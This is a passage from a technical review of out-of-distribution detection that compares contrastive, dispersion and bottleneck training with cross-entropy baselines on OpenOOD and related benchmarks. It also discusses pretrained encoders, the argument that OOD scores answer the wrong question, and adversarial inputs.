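The two largest AUROC gains are over the two weakest baselines, but a weak baseline does not guarantee a large gain. The baselines also left plenty of room for improvement in detecting a missing newsgroup topic and papers from other years, and the penalties barely helped with either. The missing topic is the clearest near-OOD test here, and its result resembles the small or negative gains on near-OOD images.

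Evidence for bottlenecks is thinnest in text and object detection, because neither the margin loss nor SIREN limits information about the input. The graph experiments isolate the effect of VIB, but their main baselines do not include a contrastive loss, so they cannot show whether a bottleneck or a contrastive penalty works better.

None of these benchmarks uses medical scans, factory defects or network traffic, where an unfamiliar input might be a rare disease, a new kind of flaw or a new attack. Gondkar and colleagues had industrial inspection in mind but tested on handwritten digits. Unfamiliar inputs in these fields would probably resemble familiar ones more closely than a recipe resembles a film review. The small gain on a newsgroup topic left out of training may therefore indicate performance in these fields better than the near-perfect scores on text from other tasks.

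## Do the gains survive fair comparison?

The gains survive only partly. On standardised image benchmarks, dispersion and contrastive training help somewhat on CIFAR-10, but on larger datasets an ordinary network with a good novelty score usually does as well or better. These benchmarks do not include networks trained with an information bottleneck.

### What else can produce a gain

Contrastive methods usually alter their training images more heavily than ordinary training does, and this alone can affect OOD detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of augmentation with plain cross-entropy. AugMix, which blends each photograph with altered copies of itself, raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2% with ASH as the score. The choice of alteration also matters within contrastive training. On one time-series dataset in *TS-OOD* (2025), average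 AUROC was 76% when training altered the signal's magnitude and 61% when it added jitter. A fair comparison therefore requires training the cross-entropy baseline with the same alterations as the contrastive method.

Training length needs a similar control. Sun and colleagues trained SupCon for five times as many epochs as cross-entropy. Each contrastive step also usually processes two copies of every image, so contrastive training would usually use more computation even with equal epochs. Cutting it short could be unfair too, because Zhang and colleagues suspect that training methods need more time or larger models to work on ImageNet. It is better to train models with each loss for several lengths of time and compare them at equal computation.

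Changing the detection score can improve results as much as changing the training loss. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024), replacing nearest-neighbour distance with an angle-based score raised average AUROC from 85.0% to 89.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) claims a gain of 4.14% on ImageNet from combining several layers of an unchanged network.

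Using one score for every network does not fully solve this problem, because the score may suit one loss better than another, as Keshtmand and colleagues found. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured how common such mismatches are by applying 21 scores to 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variance in AUROC. The interaction between recipe and score explained another 21%, far more than either did alone, so the best score often changes with the training recipe. A fair test therefore applies every score to every network. It reports the difference between networks under the same score and the difference when each network uses the score that did best on separate validation data.

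The encoder should be the same too, including any pretraining. Winkens and colleagues' contrastive method scored three points lower on CIFAR-100 with a narrower network, so comparing the wider version with a smaller baseline would have attributed some of the effect of network size to the contrastive loss. A more accurate encoder is not always a better detector. Two vision transformers in Zhang and colleagues' tests classified ImageNet about five points more accurately than a ResNet-50 but had no clear advantage in detection. Krumpl and colleagues found that detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50 (76.2%) and then declined slightly. Some training methods that improve accuracy, such as training on blended images, compress the representations and make those of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

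Researchers can also overstate a method's gains by tuning it on the unfamiliar images used to test it. Zhang and colleagues list several well-known papers that did this. For their own benchmark, they choose settings on separate images whose classes do not appear in the tests. Some information still leaks through on the CIFAR benchmarks, because the validation images come from TinyImageNet, which also supplies one of the near-OOD test sets. A stricter control would be to take the validation images from a dataset that none of the tests use, or to choose every setting on familiar data alone.

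Finally, detectors may score well by flagging processing artefacts rather than new classes. Resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet contain obvious artefacts of this kind. Zhang and colleagues leave these sets out, but Janiak and colleagues' 2023 results include resized images from both sources. A harder test treats corrupted or restyled pictures of known classes as in-distribution. When Zhang and colleagues did this on ImageNet, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points for most methods, and from 76.0% to 60.8% for softmax confidence. Even on sets chosen to be near-OOD, these detectors apparently rely heavily on changes in image conditions.

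### What the standardised benchmarks show

OpenOOD v1.5 covers about 40 methods. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times for each method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For the full ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 and a single run. The table gives AUROC on near-OOD images, then far-OOD images. Relative Mahalanobis distance is an input's distance to the closest class minus its distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. This reduces the influence of directions in which an input is unusual for every class.

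| Training and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, softmax confidence | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| Cross-entropy, energy | 87.6% / 91.2% | 80.9% / 79.8% | 82.5% / 90.9% | 75.9% / 89.5% |
| Cross-entropy, relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% / 92.2% | 80.2% / 82.9% | 82.6% / 88.1% | 77.0% / 86.4% |
| CIDER | 90.7% / 94.7% | 73.1% / 80.5% | 80.6% / 90.7% | 69.0% / 92.2% |

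CIDER is the best of the four on CIFAR-10, but on the other three training sets it is the worst on near-OOD images, by two to seven points. It also loses its far-OOD lead on ImageNet when compared with ASH, a stronger score that reached 95.7% on far-OOD images and 78.2% on near-OOD images with an ordinary network.

CIDER scores images by nearest-neighbour distance, so comparing it with an ordinary network that uses the same score shows more directly what its training adds. On CIFAR-10, the training added 0.1 points on near-OOD images and 1.8 on far-OOD images. On ImageNet, it lost 2.1 points on near-OOD images but added 2.0 on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-200, it lost 1.0 points on near-OOD images and 2.5 on far-OOD images, though CIDER's results there varied by nearly two points between runs. On CIFAR-100, it lost 1.9 points on far-OOD images, where Ming and colleagues had reported a large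 gain with different test sets and a larger network.

Tight, well-separated classes may still help. Zhang and colleagues mostly used the settings from each method's official code, which may not have been tuned for ImageNet. CIDER's usual 128 dimensions are also too few to space a thousand classes equally. PALM scores 93.0% on the far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, about ten points above relative Mahalanobis distance in the table, although PALM's developers reported that score themselves.

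Tack and colleagues' contrastive method, which uses rotated images, did less well and was also much less accurate at classifying familiar images. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 89.5% on near-OOD images and 92.0% on far-OOD ones, but its accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 95.1% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy was 61.6% against 77.3%, and its far-OOD AUROC was 66.3%, well below that of softmax confidence. A network that classifies so much worse than the baseline may not have trained properly, so the CIFAR-100 result is weak evidence about contrastive learning in general. The method needed too much computation for Zhang and colleagues to run it on ImageNet. Tack and colleagues had already found rotation unsuitable for textures, and *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2024) notes the same limit for MVTecAD, a set of industrial inspection images.

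CIDER has no accuracy figure because it trains an encoder without a final classifier. Most of the other training methods lower accuracy by less than one point. Two of the best methods on CIFAR-10 use no contrastive loss. Wei and colleagues' logit normalisation reached 92.3% on near-OOD images and 96.7% on far-OOD ones, and a network trained to predict how far an image had been rotated reached 92.7% on near-OOD images. Neither has a clear advantage on ImageNet.

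Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, used the same benchmark to compare more basic losses. Triplet loss, an older loss related to the contrastive ones, penalises the network unless an image is closer to another image of its class than to an image of a different class by a set margin. Prototype loss trains the network to classify an image by its distance to learned class centres, and adds a penalty on its distance to the correct centre. Each table cell gives near-OOD AUROC, far-OOD AUROC and accuracy, averaged over five runs.

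| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.2% / 91.0% / 95.0% | 80.9% / 80.5% / 77.1% | 83.5% / 91.2% / 86.7% |
| Triplet | 88.9% / 92.3% / 93.6% | 77.0% / 80.5% / 69.0% | 74.4% / 84.7% / 68.1% |
| Prototype | 87.9% / 91.3% / 95.1% | 80.0% / 79.9% / 78.2% | 80.8% / 89.7% / 86.1% |

Like CIDER, triplet loss brings a small gain on CIFAR-10 but does worse on near-OOD images when there are more classes. Genç and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is the most reliable default, but note that their comparison does not fully separate the effect of the loss from that of the score. Triplet networks used nearest-neighbour distance, while the others used softmax confidence or entropy.

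The prototype result provides little evidence about the effect of compactness. Genç and colleagues chose the weight of the compactness penalty by classification accuracy, which led to weights of only 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on the other two datasets. A stronger penalty might have improved or worsened detection. They also did not test SupCon.

Neither benchmark paper includes a bottleneck method. Mondal and colleagues tested their shaping functions on OpenOOD, but these functions do not change how the network is trained. For bottlenecks that act during training, the best evidence is still each paper's own comparison, such as the one for the Distance Aware Bottleneck on CIFAR-10. That test used a much larger network than OpenOOD's ResNet-18, so its results are not directly comparable with those in the tables.

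### Large pretrained encoders

All the networks above learned their features from the familiar dataset. Many engineers now start from an encoder pretrained on a far larger collection. Lu and colleagues treat detection with such models as a separate category in their survey, partly because the meaning of "out-of-distribution" changes. The training data of an encoder pretrained on images from the internet probably included zebras. If its user only wants to recognise cats and dogs, a zebra is still unfamiliar in the sense that it is not one of the user's classes.

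CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match photographs with their captions through a contrastive loss. It can classify without further training, by comparing an image's vector $u$ with a vector $t_c$ for the name of each class:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{u^{\top} t_c / \tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u^{\top} t_j / \tau}}$$

MCM, a detection method from 2022, uses the largest of these probabilities as its confidence score. This is softmax confidence with text in place of a trained last layer. The temperature affects how sharply the score separates a good match from a poor one. If an image has cosines of 0.30 and 0.20 with two class names, the larger probability is 52% at a temperature of 1 but 73% at 0.1. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), most detectors built on CLIP also depend on extra data or other models, which makes them hard to compare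 with a simple baseline.

Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with a classifier trained on ImageNet, using vision transformers of the same size. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images, but the near-OOD results were mixed. They also tested DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels on a very large image collection. With only a linear classifier trained on top, it beat the ImageNet classifier in every detection test and in accuracy.

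This result supports learning without labels, but it does not show that contrastive penalties help on small datasets. DINOv2 had far more training data than the ImageNet classifier, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the objective. To measure what a penalty adds to a pretrained encoder, researchers would need to fine-tune the encoder with and without the penalty. They would also need to test the unchanged encoder with a good detection score, because fine-tuning can remove useful features, as the text experiments with RoBERTa suggested.

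Scale has not solved near-OOD detection either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders up to the largest DINOv2 on ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes that closely resemble ImageNet's. Even a linear classifier trained on labelled examples from both sets had an AUROC below 95% on DINOv2's features. The best ordinary OOD score, which used no such examples, had an AUROC well below the classifier's.

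### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues use these results in a broader argument, which applies to nearly every method described so far. It has four steps:

1. The task is to decide whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.
2. Scores based on features measure something else, namely whether the input's representation is far from those of the training data. Scores based on confidence measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose.
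3. An unfamiliar input can have an ordinary representation and a confident prediction, while a familiar input can have an unusual representation or an uncertain prediction.
4. No change to the score can fix these errors, because a network trained only to separate known classes has no reason to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

They support the third step for features with a small experiment. A ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate, but it gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and its Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

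Li and colleagues divided the errors of Mahalanobis distance in larger networks into two main parts. They first trained a linear classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and took its remaining error as the part that no feature-based score could remove. They then chose the feature directions that worked best for one unfamiliar set. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average, so the features often held useful information that irrelevant directions had diluted in the score. But the best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, and engineers do not know in advance which set they will face.

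Some of the error that Li and colleagues treat as irreducible may be reducible, because a linear classifier does not set an upper limit on how well familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be separated. For example, if familiar inputs lie at −1 and 1 along some direction and unfamiliar ones lie at 0, no linear classifier can separate them, but the distance to the nearest familiar input separates them perfectly.

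The evidence about confidence is stronger. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. Networks are rightly unsure how to label these familiar images, and the scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, networks were about as confident on pictures of striped textures as on familiar images. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar problem across 56 networks. The AUROC of softmax confidence was 90.7% for familiar images the network had classified correctly, but 67.7% for those it had misclassified. For nearest-neighbour distance, it fell only from 89.1% to 84.0%, so misclassified images are much less likely to be mistaken for novel ones when distance is the score.

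One of Li and colleagues' language examples is less convincing. A model learned from one collection of sentence pairs to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, and it then accepted more than 95% of pairs from another collection, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same task with the same three answers, so a model that generalises well could be right to accept its pairs.

### How the argument applies to bottlenecks and contrastive losses

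The fourth step applies most directly to methods that learn only from class labels, such as SupCon, CIDER, PALM and VIB. It applies less well to instance contrast, Jeong and colleagues' nuisance representation and the reconstruction in *VI-OOD*. These three reward the network for encoding details that the labels do not require, but not specifically for encoding those that expose unfamiliar inputs, so the problem of irrelevant directions remains.

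The rate of a VIB network and the distance to a DAB codebook face a further objection. Both treat an input as unfamiliar when it is improbable under a model of the familiar data. Li and colleagues point out that the probability of being OOD depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

A density model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones have mean 2 and the same spread. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking them by $x$ gives 92.1%, but this ranking corresponds to a very poor model of the familiar data, with its mean moved infinitely far to the left.

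They found the same effect in real features. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the features of an ImageNet network, then made its covariances steadily less accurate, and detection steadily improved. A marginal that fits the training data better is therefore not guaranteed to give a better novelty score, although it helped in the experiments with DAB.

The best reply to Li and colleagues uses their own example. If the unfamiliar inputs had mean −2 instead of 2, ranking by $x$ would give an AUROC of 7.9%, far worse than guessing, while distance from 0 would still give 85.5%. When the mean is 2, using distance, the "wrong" score, loses about seven points. A detector without OOD examples can't compute the ratio, because it depends on inputs that nobody has seen, and no detector is best for every kind of unfamiliar input. Measuring how unusual an input looks is a reasonable substitute when the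 input could come from anywhere.

On this view, the argument rules out a guarantee but not useful detection. Many of the scores above have AUROCs of 80% to 95% on inputs they were not tuned for, and Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining over many classes generally helps. We therefore have to measure case by case whether a penalty makes the substitute question a better one.

The reply justifies scores that measure how unusual a representation is, but it doesn't address encoders that represent dogs the same way as cats. Such overlap is most common with near-OOD inputs, where the penalties have also helped least. Adding an "anything else" class avoids the problem only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network later receives. In Li and colleagues' test, a network whose extra class contained cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar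 but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which looked more like the porcupines among its known classes.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

None of the results so far test inputs chosen to defeat the detector. An adversary might want an unfamiliar input accepted, or a familiar one rejected so that the system stops working. AUROC averages performance over a fixed test set, so it doesn't measure how easily an adversary can find inputs that the detector gets wrong. Even without altering any images, someone who submits 22 unrelated unfamiliar ones to a detector with an FPR95 of 10% has about a 90% chance of getting at least one accepted.

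Contrastive features have shown some promise for detecting deliberately altered images. CADet, proposed by Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues in 2022, uses a contrastive network trained without labels. It makes several randomly transformed copies of an image and checks how similar their representations are to one another and to those of familiar images. On ImageNet, it detected adversarially altered images better than earlier detectors. It performed about as well as existing methods at detecting new classes in ImageNet-O and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. As in the test of DAB, ImageNet-O puts competing softmax-based detectors at a disadvantage.

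Detecting images made to fool a classifier is also easier than withstanding an attacker who knows about the detector. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Inkawhich and colleagues as showing that OOD detectors give attackers another target, and that existing detectors are easy to compromise. Zhang and colleagues also warn that scores such as nearest-neighbour distance require storing representations of the training data, which creates a privacy risk. Most contrastive and dispersion methods use such scores.

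The training penalties do not guarantee protection against an adversary, because none of them controls where unfamiliar inputs land. The adversary needs only one unfamiliar input that falls inside a familiar cluster, and tighter clusters only shrink the region it has to reach.

Adversarial training, the usual way to make a classifier's labels more robust, seems to make ordinary OOD detection worse. Krumpl and colleagues tested networks trained this way at increasing strengths. Without adversarial alteration, accuracy was 75.9% and average AUROC was 88.9%. These fell to 70.5% and 86.0% at a moderate strength, and to 56.2% and 74.5% in one of the most strongly trained networks. Krumpl and colleagues attribute part of this to smaller gaps between the logits. The tests used ordinary unfamiliar images, so they do not show how well these networks would detect inputs chosen to evade them. Anyone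 who expects an adversary would have to test the encoder and score together, against attacks aimed at both.
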